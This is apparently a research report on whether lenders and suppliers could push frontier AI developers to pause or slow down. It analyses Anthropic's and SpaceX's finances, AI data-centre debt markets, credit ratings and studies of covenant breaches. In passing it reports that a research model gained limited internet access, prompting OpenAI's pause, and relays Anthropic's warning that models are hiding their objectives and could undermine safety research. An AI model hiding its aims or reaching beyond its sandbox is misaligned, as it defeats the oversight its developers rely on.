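A lender's strongest threat is to demand all its money back at once. This threat has little force against Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand before its listing, enough to repay a fully drawn credit line many times over. Anthropic also does not need to borrow to cover its running costs. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it has spent very little of the $141 billion it raised and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

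SpaceX has less financial room. It held $51.3 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of September, up from $24.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). That is enough to repay its June bonds twice. But SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on equipment, buildings and other long-lived assets in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). At that rate, with no income, the cash would run out in less than eight months. SpaceX has also agreed to pay up to $8.5 billion in cash for radio spectrum in a deal due to close in November 2027.

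SpaceX could slow its spending if it had to, so its existing lenders can't easily force it to do anything. The companies it asks for new money have more power, because it can't keep building at this speed without them. The company that leases chips to SpaceX had that power in late 2026, and the protection it is known to have gained was a 15% upfront payment.

Lenders can also charge a risky borrower more, but the sums are small for a company of SpaceX's size. The interest rate on the bridge loan depends on SpaceX's credit ratings. A fall from the lowest investment-grade rating to the one below would have added half a percentage point, or $100 million a year on the full $20 billion. In the third quarter, SpaceX spent $100 million on capital projects every half-day.

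### What developers owe their suppliers

A paused developer's largest payments would go to suppliers and lessors. At the rates it announced, SpaceX pays about $1.46 billion a year in interest on its $25 billion of bonds, or roughly $360 million over 90 days. Rent on its newest chip lease should eventually reach about $3.2 billion a quarter, almost nine times as much.

According to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, after a reduced fee in May and June 2026. Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the figure.

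A lender hands over its money up front, so it wants promises about the borrower's conduct until the loan is repaid, whereas a supplier provides computing month by month and its main protection is that it can stop. A developer can end a loan by repaying it, but it usually can't get out of a take-or-pay contract with a supplier for much less than the contract is worth.

| Anthropic's obligation | Would it continue during a pause? | What gives Anthropic room |
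|---|---|---|
| Interest on the bank credit line | Yes, on any money drawn | It can repay from cash |
| Equipment fees owed to Broadcom | Yes | It can pay up to $42 billion in notes |
| Monthly payments to SpaceX | Yes | It can leave on 90 days' notice |
| Take-or-pay contracts | Yes, once the supplier provides the capacity | It can use the chips for other work |

SpaceX can end its contract with Anthropic on the same notice, and the published wording doesn't require it to show that Anthropic did anything wrong. SpaceX could therefore tell Anthropic to adopt a particular safety measure or find other chips. A bank normally has no such power over a borrower that meets the terms of its loan.

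SpaceX has strong reasons not to use it this way. Anthropic's payments come to $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of what SpaceX's AI and computing business took in during the September quarter. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic through Grok, so Anthropic might suspect that a safety demand was meant to slow a rival.

These payments also affect whether SpaceX could afford to pause. Over 90 days, Anthropic would pay SpaceX slightly more than SpaceX owes in bond interest and rent on its newest lease combined. SpaceX could stop training Grok and still cover both with Anthropic's payments, as long as Anthropic remained a customer.

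### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes legislation covering all frontier developers. One provision would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

During such a wait, Anthropic would pay SpaceX between $2.5 billion and $3.75 billion under their contract, but it would waste the full amount only if every chip sat idle. Anthropic's head of computing, Tom Brown, wrote in May that the company would use the chips at Colossus, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, for inference (running finished models for customers). Customers would keep using Claude during the wait, so those chips would stay in use.

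Anthropic also gets computing from the newer Colossus 2 site, and it may have changed its plans since May. If a 90-day wait for approval of a powerful new model idled a fifth of the computing Anthropic rents from SpaceX, it would waste $750 million. Anthropic could reduce that waste by giving the idle chips to its safety researchers, who would presumably have plenty to do during the wait.

Cancelling the contract would save Anthropic no money. If it gave notice on the first day of a 90-day wait, it would keep paying until the last day, when it would need the chips again.

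SpaceX is only one supplier, so the cost of a wait should also be compared with Anthropic's total spending. Rijo says the company's $895.4 billion of commitments run over about two decades. Spread evenly, that would be about $45 billion a year, or $11 billion every 90 days. The actual payments will be uneven, and many have not started because the data centres aren't finished.

A harsher test is to assume Anthropic sold nothing for a quarter but kept paying all its costs. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so its costs were about $17.5 billion. About $2.0 billion of that was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, which leaves $15.5 billion.

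| What Anthropic might pay with nothing to show for it | Amount | Share of its $131 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's fees for 60 days | $2.5 billion | 1.9% |
| SpaceX's fees for 90 days | $3.75 billion | 2.9% |
| An even share of all its commitments for 90 days | $11.0 billion | 8.4% |
| A quarter's costs with no sales at all | $15.5 billion | 11.8% |

Every row overstates the waste from the wait Amodei proposed, because Anthropic would keep selling its existing models and using most of its chips. Fixed payments alone therefore give Anthropic little reason to skip a single wait of this length. They would matter more if Anthropic had to wait before every major model, or once more of its long contracts had started, and far more to a developer with the same bills but only a few billion dollars in the bank.

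Short computing contracts make a long pause cheaper, but they cost more in normal times. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to the donation charge and to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which it said costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts. A developer that wanted the freedom to stop for a year could keep some contracts short and accept the higher price, but one trying to cut costs will sign longer contracts, which make it harder to stop.

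The larger cost of waiting is probably delayed sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a late model had held revenue at its second-quarter level, Anthropic would have lost more revenue than it pays SpaceX in a quarter. Nobody can say how much of the growth came from new models, and customers who had to wait might have bought later. But a developer that waited alone could permanently lose customers to rivals. That loss would fall mostly on shareholders, since lenders to a company with this much cash would still expect to be repaid.

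### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI has shown that a developer with heavy computing bills can stop some of its work. It halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In August, it had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Axios reported a shorter list of suspended work at the time.

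There seems to be no public estimate of what the September pause cost. OpenAI's 2025 costs were $34 billion, or about $1 billion for every eleven days. Its spending has probably grown since, but the pause covered only its most advanced models, so it would have wasted much less than eleven days of total costs.

The case shows that fixed payments didn't prevent a short pause after an obvious failure, but it is weaker evidence about longer pauses. This one lasted eleven days, and a company may find it easier to catch up on that much training than to explain to investors why a finished product is three months late.

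### What Anthropic tells investors about slowing down

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that, because its models increasingly do its safety research, misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) could undermine that research. Some models have become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

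Anthropic warned investors that it might develop models too quickly to put adequate safety measures in place, and that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It also warned that an incident at another developer could hurt its business, which gives Anthropic's lenders some reason to care about the whole industry's conduct, although they have no contract with its rivals.

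The risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. The section's length is weak evidence of how cautious Anthropic is, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors who lose money. Anthropic's statements to investors about slowing down reveal more.

In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved what it calls "closing the loop", in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On this account, Anthropic worries much more about competitors than about paying its bills,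 so easier payment terms from a bank during a pause would not persuade it to slow down.

Anthropic's own safety rules may still slow it down. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles increasingly dangerous models, imposes extra requirements once AI dramatically speeds up progress. Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus of 2 November that it might "imminently" reach that point. Eight days later, it announced in a further amendment that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models.

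Anthropic's directors have legal discretion to order a pause that costs shareholders money. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's contracts would still require it to pay its suppliers during a pause.

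Anthropic has already accepted a commercial loss to keep limits on how its models are used. It refused to let the US government use them for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. A lender concerned only with repayment would have had reason to advise Anthropic to give in.

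## What lenders to AI projects have reacted to

Loan contracts show what worried lenders at signing. Their concerns since then can be seen in the prices they charge, the loans they refuse and the terms they demand. In 2025 most AI borrowers raised money easily. By autumn 2026 many had to pay more or accept terms that lenders had not asked for a year earlier.

*AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (Callanan and Seligson, December 2025) reported that one property developer had asked to borrow 150% of a data centre's construction cost, arguing that the building would be worth much more once a tenant was paying rent. Lenders had agreed at least $175 billion of American data-centre deals that year. The concerns raised were all about repayment. Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, questioned whether it was wise to accept 30 years of technological uncertainty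 for a yield about one percentage point above that on US government debt. Sceptics feared that the industry would build too many data centres, that borrowers had taken on too much debt, and that construction loans would be hard to refinance in three to five years.

A rich company's guarantee could settle lenders' worries. Lenders competed to finance Meta's Louisiana campus because Meta had agreed to cover part of any loss, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

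### The tightening of autumn 2026

CleanSpark, a bitcoin-mining company that is developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors "big concessions" to sell its bonds, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. According to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese summary of that report, CleanSpark sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, with interest of 7.875%, and promised to repay the principal in stages. The discount cost it about $35 million, and the staged repayment will leave it less to refinance when the bonds mature. Meta can easily afford its rent, so investors were probably more worried about whether CleanSpark would finish the building on time.

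Oracle gave lenders another reason to worry about construction. In November 2025 about 20 banks lent roughly $18 billion for a campus in New Mexico tied to Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). On 24 September 2026, with the campus facing delays in its power supply, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, a formal claim that events outside a company's control excuse it from an obligation or let it postpone one. Oracle wanted to defer payments if the campus wasn't ready in 2028, but said that such notices "do not, by themselves, establish a project delay". Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026) relays this account of the notice from Bloomberg, along with a Financial Times report that dealers were quoting the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. If the lenders sold all the loans at 90 cents, they would lose about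 $1.8 billion.

The notice can't fully explain the discount. Wallstreetcn, the site that carried the Chinese summary, ran a headline on 19 September, five days earlier, about the loans selling poorly even at a discount. People familiar with the loan also told The Information that Oracle would owe its rent even if the power never arrived. But one banker expected the notice to make some banks ask for stricter protection.

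In October, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were looking for lenders to Volta, a cloud company founded that year with money from Nvidia and others. Volta wanted $5 billion for a data centre in Norway, where Anthropic had signed a six-year contract for computing. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check on the AI-financing boom*, took the high interest rates and a provision about credit ratings as signs that lenders were nervous. The two loans offered a yield of 11.21% to 11.75% and had no credit rating, according to a Chinese report by 李, *不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？*, which drew on Bloomberg and the data service PitchBook LCD.

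The two banks promised to supply $1.3 billion of the deal themselves if investors didn't want it. That money would stay in cash as security for the rent on the building. They promised only to try to find investors for the other $3.7 billion, which would buy about 36,000 Nvidia chips. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* that the loans last six years, as long as Anthropic's contract, but Volta's lease on the building lasts sixteen.

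Lenders then became cautious about stronger borrowers too. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026), published on 9 November, cited sources who said that banks that had been competing for AI deals a few weeks before were now reluctant to finance more, even with support from Anthropic or Google. Technology shares had fallen sharply four days earlier, and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections had raised the prospect of more oversight of data centres. Some lenders had also lent as much to the industry as they wanted to that year. Since January, the spread on ten-year bonds from the largest cloud companies had widened by about half a percentage point, compared with a fifth of a point for strong industrial companies with no tie to AI.

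Reuters also reported that lenders tested whether a project's cash flow would survive a recession and studied its service obligations, deadlines and the conditions under which a large customer could cut its payments or leave. In Asia, the decisive factors were whether a site had electricity, whether it was ready to build on and how firmly tenants had committed, according to *Data centre lenders tighten scrutiny as Asia's power constraints bite* (Asthana, 2026).

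Customers' rights to cancel contracts are a danger to lenders. If OpenAI cancels a CoreWeave order after a 30-day outside delay, it can reclaim prepaid fees for computing it hasn't received. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave reclassified $1.9 billion of customers' prepayments "as contracts became cancellable", according to Cape Fear Advisors.

If lenders look more closely at exit rights, a developer could find it harder to slow down. Lenders who insist on contracts that the developer, as a customer, can't leave make a long pause more expensive without considering whether pausing would be a good idea.

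JPMorgan and Citigroup also want investors to take on part of the possible losses on AI loans that the banks will keep, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026). Like other lenders who buy protection against default, the banks would then have less reason to enforce the loans' covenants.

Lending had not stopped by 4 December, when the data-centre company TeraWulf was preparing to sell about $5 billion of bonds to build a site in Kentucky for Anthropic.

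### Whose credit sets the price

CoreWeave's debts show most clearly that lenders watch the customer whose contract backs a loan. On 25 November 2026, CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, a price at which a buyer would earn 17.9% a year if every payment were made. That month, CoreWeave told investors to expect a yield of 7% to 7.5% on its next loan, which was backed by chips and a Meta contract. Meta's own five-year notes paid 5.85%.

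CoreWeave would run the computers in either case, but the loan's expected yield was only about 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points above Meta's and more than 10 points below CoreWeave's. Part of the gap with CoreWeave comes from the collateral, since the loan's lenders could seize chips and the noteholders could not. But chip collateral alone doesn't explain the low yield, because CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan from the summer was also secured by chips and yielded about 10.4%.

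| Debt | Who or what lenders mainly rely on | Yield or interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Senior notes on Google chips leased to Anthropic (June 2026) | Broadcom | 5.75% |
| Meta's five-year notes (November 2026) | Meta | 5.85% |
| CoreWeave's planned loan (November 2026) | Meta's contract, and chips | 7% to 7.5% |
| Junior notes on the same Google chips (June 2026) | Anthropic, and chips | 8.5% |
| CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan (July 2026) | Customers' contracts, chips and CoreWeave | About 10.4% |
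| Volta's loans (October 2026) | Anthropic's contract, chips and a new company | 11.21% to 11.75% |
| CoreWeave's unsecured notes (25 November 2026) | CoreWeave | 17.9% |

Anthropic is the customer in three of these rows, at rates from 5.75% to nearly 12%. It tests its models the same way whichever chips it uses, so its safety practices can't explain the differences. The two classes of notes on the Google chips make the best comparison, because investors bought them in the same deal. Those with Broadcom's backing pay 5.75% and those without it pay 8.5%, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. Holders of the 8.5% notes are also repaid second, which accounts for part of the difference.

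This comparison can't rule out that all of Anthropic's lenders charge a little for the risk of a disaster. If they do, the amount is small, since a lender with Broadcom's backing accepted slightly less than Meta's own noteholders received five months later.

CoreWeave began marketing a new loan at the end of November at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). The margin on the floating-rate part of its Meta-backed loan in March was 2.25 points. The increase may reflect the harsher market, but the two loans also have different terms.

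Meta's payments depend on CoreWeave delivering the computing. A lender that relies on those payments still has to watch whether CoreWeave opens its data centres on time and keeps them running, but it has much less reason to watch what Meta trains there.

Of CoreWeave's lenders, the holders of its unsecured notes have the most to fear from its failure, because they have no claim on particular chips or customer contracts. If they expected to recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, the 12 points they earn above Meta's rate would compensate them for roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year (12 divided by the 60 points they would lose). Some of the 12 points probably compensates them for uncertainty, so they may think the chance of default is lower. Even so, they have a strong motive to monitor CoreWeave but little power to direct it.

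Lenders who must wait longer also charge more. In August, Meta paid 0.41 percentage points more than the US government on a bond with about four years to run, and between 1.4 and 1.8 points more on one due in 2066, according to the Patterson and Mallaby podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*. Someone who holds the 2066 bond until it is due could lose money from a harm that surfaces in 2045, unlike a lender whose loan runs for six years. But the extra yield is weak evidence of how likely such harm is, because it also compensates lenders for inflation, changes in technology and the difficulty of selling the bond.

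### What credit ratings have followed

Rating agencies publish opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay. The upper part of their scale is called investment grade, and many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold only limited amounts of debt rated below it. The ratings on AI projects have followed the financial strength of whoever pays the rent.

Moody's rated CoreWeave's March loan A3, and DBRS rated it A (low). It was the first investment-grade loan secured on GPUs and their customer contracts without recourse to the parent company, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Secures $8.5B for AI Cloud Expansion*. The contracts were with Meta and worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). The May 2026 loan, with two unnamed customers, was rated only Ba2/BB+, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Ba2 is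 five steps below A3 on Moody's scale and below investment grade, even though CoreWeave guarantees the May loan and gives the March one little backing.

S&P rated the bonds for Meta's Louisiana campus A+ because of Meta's backing, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025).

Judging by the published explanations, none of these ratings depended on how safe any developer's models were. A rating agency would have reason to consider a safety failure only if it threatened repayment.

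Anthropic's credit rating could soon matter a good deal. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale to Build Anthropic's 401MW Kentucky Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google will back the rent on the site only until Anthropic earns an investment-grade rating. The leases run for 20 years and are worth about $19 billion. Once Google's backing ends, the bondholders will depend on Anthropic for much longer than any of the chip lenders do. A rating agency that took serious incidents into account would then have real influence over what Anthropic's landlords pay to borrow.

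### When American chip rules became a loan term

In November 2026, Citigroup and JPMorgan asked for a promise about who uses a borrower's computers. Terms they added to a possible loan make Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, responsible for following US rules on chip exports. The terms also cover the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. A breach could let the banks declare a default on the loan, which might grow to $6.6 billion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). The loan documents could still change.

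Bridge had sold computing in Malaysia to Megaspeed, which the US government is investigating over whether it smuggled Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Bridge replaced Megaspeed with another customer early in 2026 and told its lenders in February, but the two American banks still wanted wording more specific than the usual sanctions clause.

About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their banks had changed nothing, and that American banks had more to lose if something went wrong. Lenders everywhere would suffer if a borrower like Bridge lost its customers or its chips, so default risk doesn't easily explain why only the American banks acted. They more likely acted because they are more exposed to American law, which also seems to explain the strict sanctions clause in CoreWeave's loan.

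The case is the best evidence from 2026 that lenders will try to control how a borrower's customers use AI chips. The lenders did so only when faced with detailed rules, a government investigation and a risk to the banks themselves. The rules concern who may use the chips, so an American company on no government list could train a dangerous model on them without breaking the new terms.

### Looking for a reaction to safety incidents

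If lenders reacted to a safety incident without telling journalists, the reaction could still show up in the daily prices of AI companies' bonds and loans, or of credit default swaps, which pay out if a named borrower defaults. But in autumn 2026, the most obvious dates to check fell close to other news that could have moved the same prices.

OpenAI's September pause began on the 20th, and Oracle sent its notice about the New Mexico campus four days later. Either event could explain any fall in the price of Oracle's debt that week, since OpenAI is one of the customers Oracle builds for.

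Claims Journal reported that nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five AI companies on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models. Share prices had plunged a week earlier, after the midterm elections. Within days of the suit, the US government issued new rules on Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad, and Anthropic listed its shares. The 17.9% yield on CoreWeave's notes dates from 25 November, but Reuters had reported a sharp drop in the company's bond prices three days before the suit. The bank pullback Reuters described also preceded the suit, and Reuters doesn't mention a safety incident among the causes.

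Lenders' reaction to the suit could also be too small to notice. Suppose they thought the suit had a 1% chance of halting development, and that a halt would cost them half their money. The debt they hold should then lose half a cent on the dollar, which is small compared with the two-cent range of quotes on the New Mexico loans.

The two classes of notes on Anthropic's leased Google chips would allow a better test, because they differ mainly in Broadcom's backing and the order of repayment. If the junior notes lost value relative to the senior notes on the day investors learned of an incident at Anthropic, a general rise in interest rates would be an unlikely cause, because it would affect both. Researchers would need the hour the news came out and daily quotes for both classes, which may be hard to get for privately sold debt. To rule out a fall in the value of chips, they would also need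 several incidents and similar notes with no connection to Anthropic.

Comparing how the junior notes react to different kinds of news would also help. A fall in their price after a harmful release might mean that lenders were worried about lawsuits. If the price fell further after a developer voluntarily held back a model, lenders would be penalizing caution, and a developer that needed to borrow would have a reason to be less cautious.

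### Chinese lenders and inflated AI claims

Lenders can sometimes learn to judge a technical claim. In *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges from 2015 to 2024 and looked for those that talked about AI much more than they worked on it. They compared how much each company wrote about AI with how many AI patents it produced. They defined "AI washing" as the writing about AI that patents could not account for, after allowing for differences between companies and industries.

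China's 14th Five-Year Plan made AI a national priority in 2021 but set no penalties for exaggeration. Xu and colleagues measured how borrowing costs changed afterwards for companies that had habitually exaggerated, and subtracted the change for other companies. If the exaggerators' costs fell by 0.15 points and the others' fell by 0.30, for instance, the result would be a relative increase of 0.15 points.

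The actual increase was between 0.125 and 0.193 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the sample's average borrowing cost of 1.69%. A company that owed a billion yuan would pay about 1.3 to 1.9 million yuan more a year. Before the plan, lenders had charged the exaggerators less than other companies. Afterward, the exaggerators still paid slightly less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

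Xu and colleagues think the plan led lenders to pay more attention to AI and check companies' claims against their patents. The increase was larger for companies that more analysts followed, and smaller for those near banks or closely tied to particular suppliers and customers. It was no larger for companies that regulators had punished or questioned, which suggests lenders were not just reacting to official action.

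Patents are an imperfect measure because a company may do serious AI work and keep it secret. The researchers supported their measure by showing that companies with more unexplained talk about AI were more likely to break regulations later. Another event in 2021 could also have raised the same companies' costs.

The result gives some reason to think that lenders will look into a technical question when a government draws attention to it, even without threatening penalties. But these lenders could count public patents, and nobody publishes a comparable count of a model's dangers. They also had money at stake, because a company that falsely claims to do AI work may not earn enough to repay them.

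Lenders who check for exaggeration could even favour the more dangerous developer. Suppose two companies tell lenders that their models can find serious flaws in any bank's software, and only one claim is true. A lender who checks would give the cheaper loan to the company whose model can find them.

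## What studies of other industries found

AI lending is too recent to show how lenders change their borrowers' conduct over many years, but older industries have a longer record. Thousands of companies have broken the terms of their loans, and American regulators track workplace injuries and toxic pollution. Economists have used these records to study whether companies become safer or more dangerous when lenders gain power over them, and what happens when lenders have to pay for damage their borrowers cause.

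### What lenders do after a broken covenant

Suppose a loan requires a company to keep its net worth (its assets minus its debts) above $1 billion. A company with a net worth of $0.95 billion is almost the same as one with $1.05 billion, except that its lenders can demand all their money back. If companies just below the minimum invest much less than companies just above it, the lenders' power is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

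*How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) examined American loans from 1994 to 2005. One sample had 1,100 companies that had promised lenders a minimum net worth, and the other had 499 that had promised a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. After breaking such a promise, companies cut their quarterly investment in buildings and equipment by about 1% of the value of what they already had. They normally invested about 7.6%, so this was a cut of roughly 13%. The result was much the same among companies within 20% of the promised minimum.

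Lenders had the most effect on borrowers they did not know well and on those with a single lender. After a breach of loan terms, investment fell by 1.7% of capital at companies borrowing from a lender for the first time, but by only 0.2% at those with a long-time lender. It fell by 2.3% of capital at companies with a single lender and by 0.3% at those borrowing from a large group. Large groups of banks provided Anthropic's and OpenAI's credit lines, so the second comparison suggests that a breach would change little at either company.

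Companies with more cash also cut investment more, by 2.1% compared with 0.2% for those with less. That seems to contradict the idea that lenders have little power over a rich developer. Chava and Roberts explain the difference with Jensen's theory that managers waste spare cash, and lenders can stop the waste once they have the power. But Anthropic could repay its whole credit line rather than accept a lender's demands, unlike the companies in their sample that had plenty of cash for their size.

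Chava and Roberts had to reconstruct the covenant limits from a loan database, which is the study's main weakness. Lenders and borrowers sometimes change a loan after signing it, so some of the breaches may not have been real. The study also doesn't show whether the lost investment was worth making. Commercial lenders told the researchers that they sometimes steered borrowers away from growth and towards steadier short-term income. A developer under such pressure might sell more of its existing models and train fewer new ones.

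Bank loans also restrict investment more directly than bonds do. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2006), in *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy*, examined 3,720 loan agreements with 1,931 public companies and found that 32% capped the borrower's capital spending. Fewer than 5% of bond contracts limited investment, which fits what Smith and Warner found in the 1970s. A covenant breach made a cap 14 percentage points more likely. Almost half of the companies given a new cap had been spending more than it allowed, and fewer than 10% did so afterwards. The sample is incomplete because the researchers could match only about 40% of the loans in their database to contracts.

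A spending cap is easy to write and check, and a lender could apply one to AI chips without knowing anything about AI. It would slow a developer's training, but it would not specify which models the developer should test or how.

#### Who runs the company afterwards

Lenders generally agree to overlook a breach in return for new terms, and almost never demand immediate repayment. In 2005, for example, lenders to Digital Generation Systems cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point and halved its capital spending limit. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) uses this case to introduce a study of 8,945 American companies between 1997 and 2008.

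About 1.5% of companies forced out their chief executive each quarter before a breach of loan terms, rising to about 3% in the quarter of the breach and nearly 4% in the next. Companies' assets grew by 10% in the year before the breach, but had shrunk by 6% a year after it. Companies also hired many more turnaround specialists, and the doughnut company Krispy Kreme replaced its chief executive with one. Lenders rarely order such changes openly, because a lender that directly interferes in a company's management can become liable to the company's shareholders. But they can make clear which changes would help the company get a waiver.

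Companies usually break covenants after a period of poor results, and a board might fire a chief executive over those results anyway. Nini and colleagues answer that results had been getting worse for at least a year before the breach, while dismissals did not increase until the breach. They also controlled for the financial ratios that covenants use. Even so, a board may be reacting to the embarrassment of a breach as well as to pressure from lenders. The figures on chief executives cover only companies in the S&P 1500, an index of larger American companies.

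Breaches of loan covenants are common, and most companies survive them. Between 10% and 20% of companies report being in breach in any given year, according to a 2012 paper by Nini and colleagues. In an earlier version of the paper, only 6.6% of companies with a new breach dropped out of the sample within a year because of financial distress. Lenders to AI companies could therefore gain influence long before a borrower was close to failing.

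Lenders also affect who sits on the board. *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence* (Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano, 2018) found that the number of independent directors rose by about 24% after a breach, and that most of the new directors had links to lenders. Companies that appointed them were more likely to reduce their operational risk than those that did not. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others because companies choose whether to appoint such directors, and those that do may already have decided to be more careful. Operational risk here most likely means variation in business results, which a company can reduce even while more of its workers get hurt.

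### Injuries and pollution after a breach

In *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023) examined whether workplace safety changes after a company breaches a debt covenant. They studied 2,049 American companies between 2000 and 2017, using the same two kinds of covenant as Chava and Roberts. In the year after a breach, workplace safety violations rose by 0.07 per company, or 22% of the average of 0.31. That is about one more violation for every 14 companies. They call these violations "accidents", but the violations are enforcement actions by the federal workplace safety agency. These actions may follow an injury, a worker's complaint or a planned inspection.

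Two explanations seem plausible. After a breach, lenders may charge more and lend less, so the company has less money for safety. Or the company may cut jobs to reassure lenders, leaving the remaining workers with too much to do. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a study by Falato and Liang in which companies cut their workforce by 10% in the year after a breach.

The study is weaker than Chava and Roberts's because it compares companies with others in the same industry, not with themselves at other times. Among companies close to the covenant limit, those in breach averaged 0.38 safety violations and the rest averaged 0.16. That gap is almost three times the effect the paper attributes to the breach, so companies that break covenants are probably more dangerous places to work for other reasons too. The paper also reports that penalties rose by 83%, which is doubtful because the estimate behind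 that figure would ordinarily mean an increase of about 15%. However, a separate federal survey of injuries at large sites in hazardous industries also showed higher injury rates after a breach.

Safety violations rose after a breach at companies with heavy debts but not at those with light debts. Violations did not clearly increase where union membership was highest, perhaps because unions could resist unsafe workloads. Workers have some bargaining power inside the company that endangers them, but most people at risk from a dangerous AI model have none inside its developer.

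There is less evidence about pollution. In a study summarised by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, borrowers with environmental covenants reduced their toxic releases in response to public enforcement. The study found no evidence that financial or general covenants had the same effect.

### Whether companies short of money cut safety

A company can run short of money without breaking a covenant. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rise with a company's debt and when it unexpectedly loses cash, and fall when it unexpectedly gains cash. The link with debt is weak evidence that debt causes injuries, since companies may borrow more when their work is becoming more dangerous. The evidence from unexpected gains and losses is stronger because the company did not choose them. An earlier version (2013) compared each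 workplace with itself over time and found that these gains and losses affected injuries more at companies with heavier debts, which fits the theory of debt overhang.

Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies lose substantial value as their injury rates rise. Cutting safety spending therefore costs shareholders money, at least eventually, but a manager who needs cash this quarter may do it anyway.

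Studies of pollution give similar results. Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, used three events that changed how much money companies had for reasons probably unrelated to pollution. Public companies released fewer toxic chemicals when money became easier to get. The effect of tight finances was greater where regulators enforced the law less strictly, which suggests that companies weigh the cost of controlling pollution against the cost of being caught. Goetz (2018), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility*, found that after a change in US monetary policy made borrowing easier for some companies, their plants released less pollution and did more to control it.

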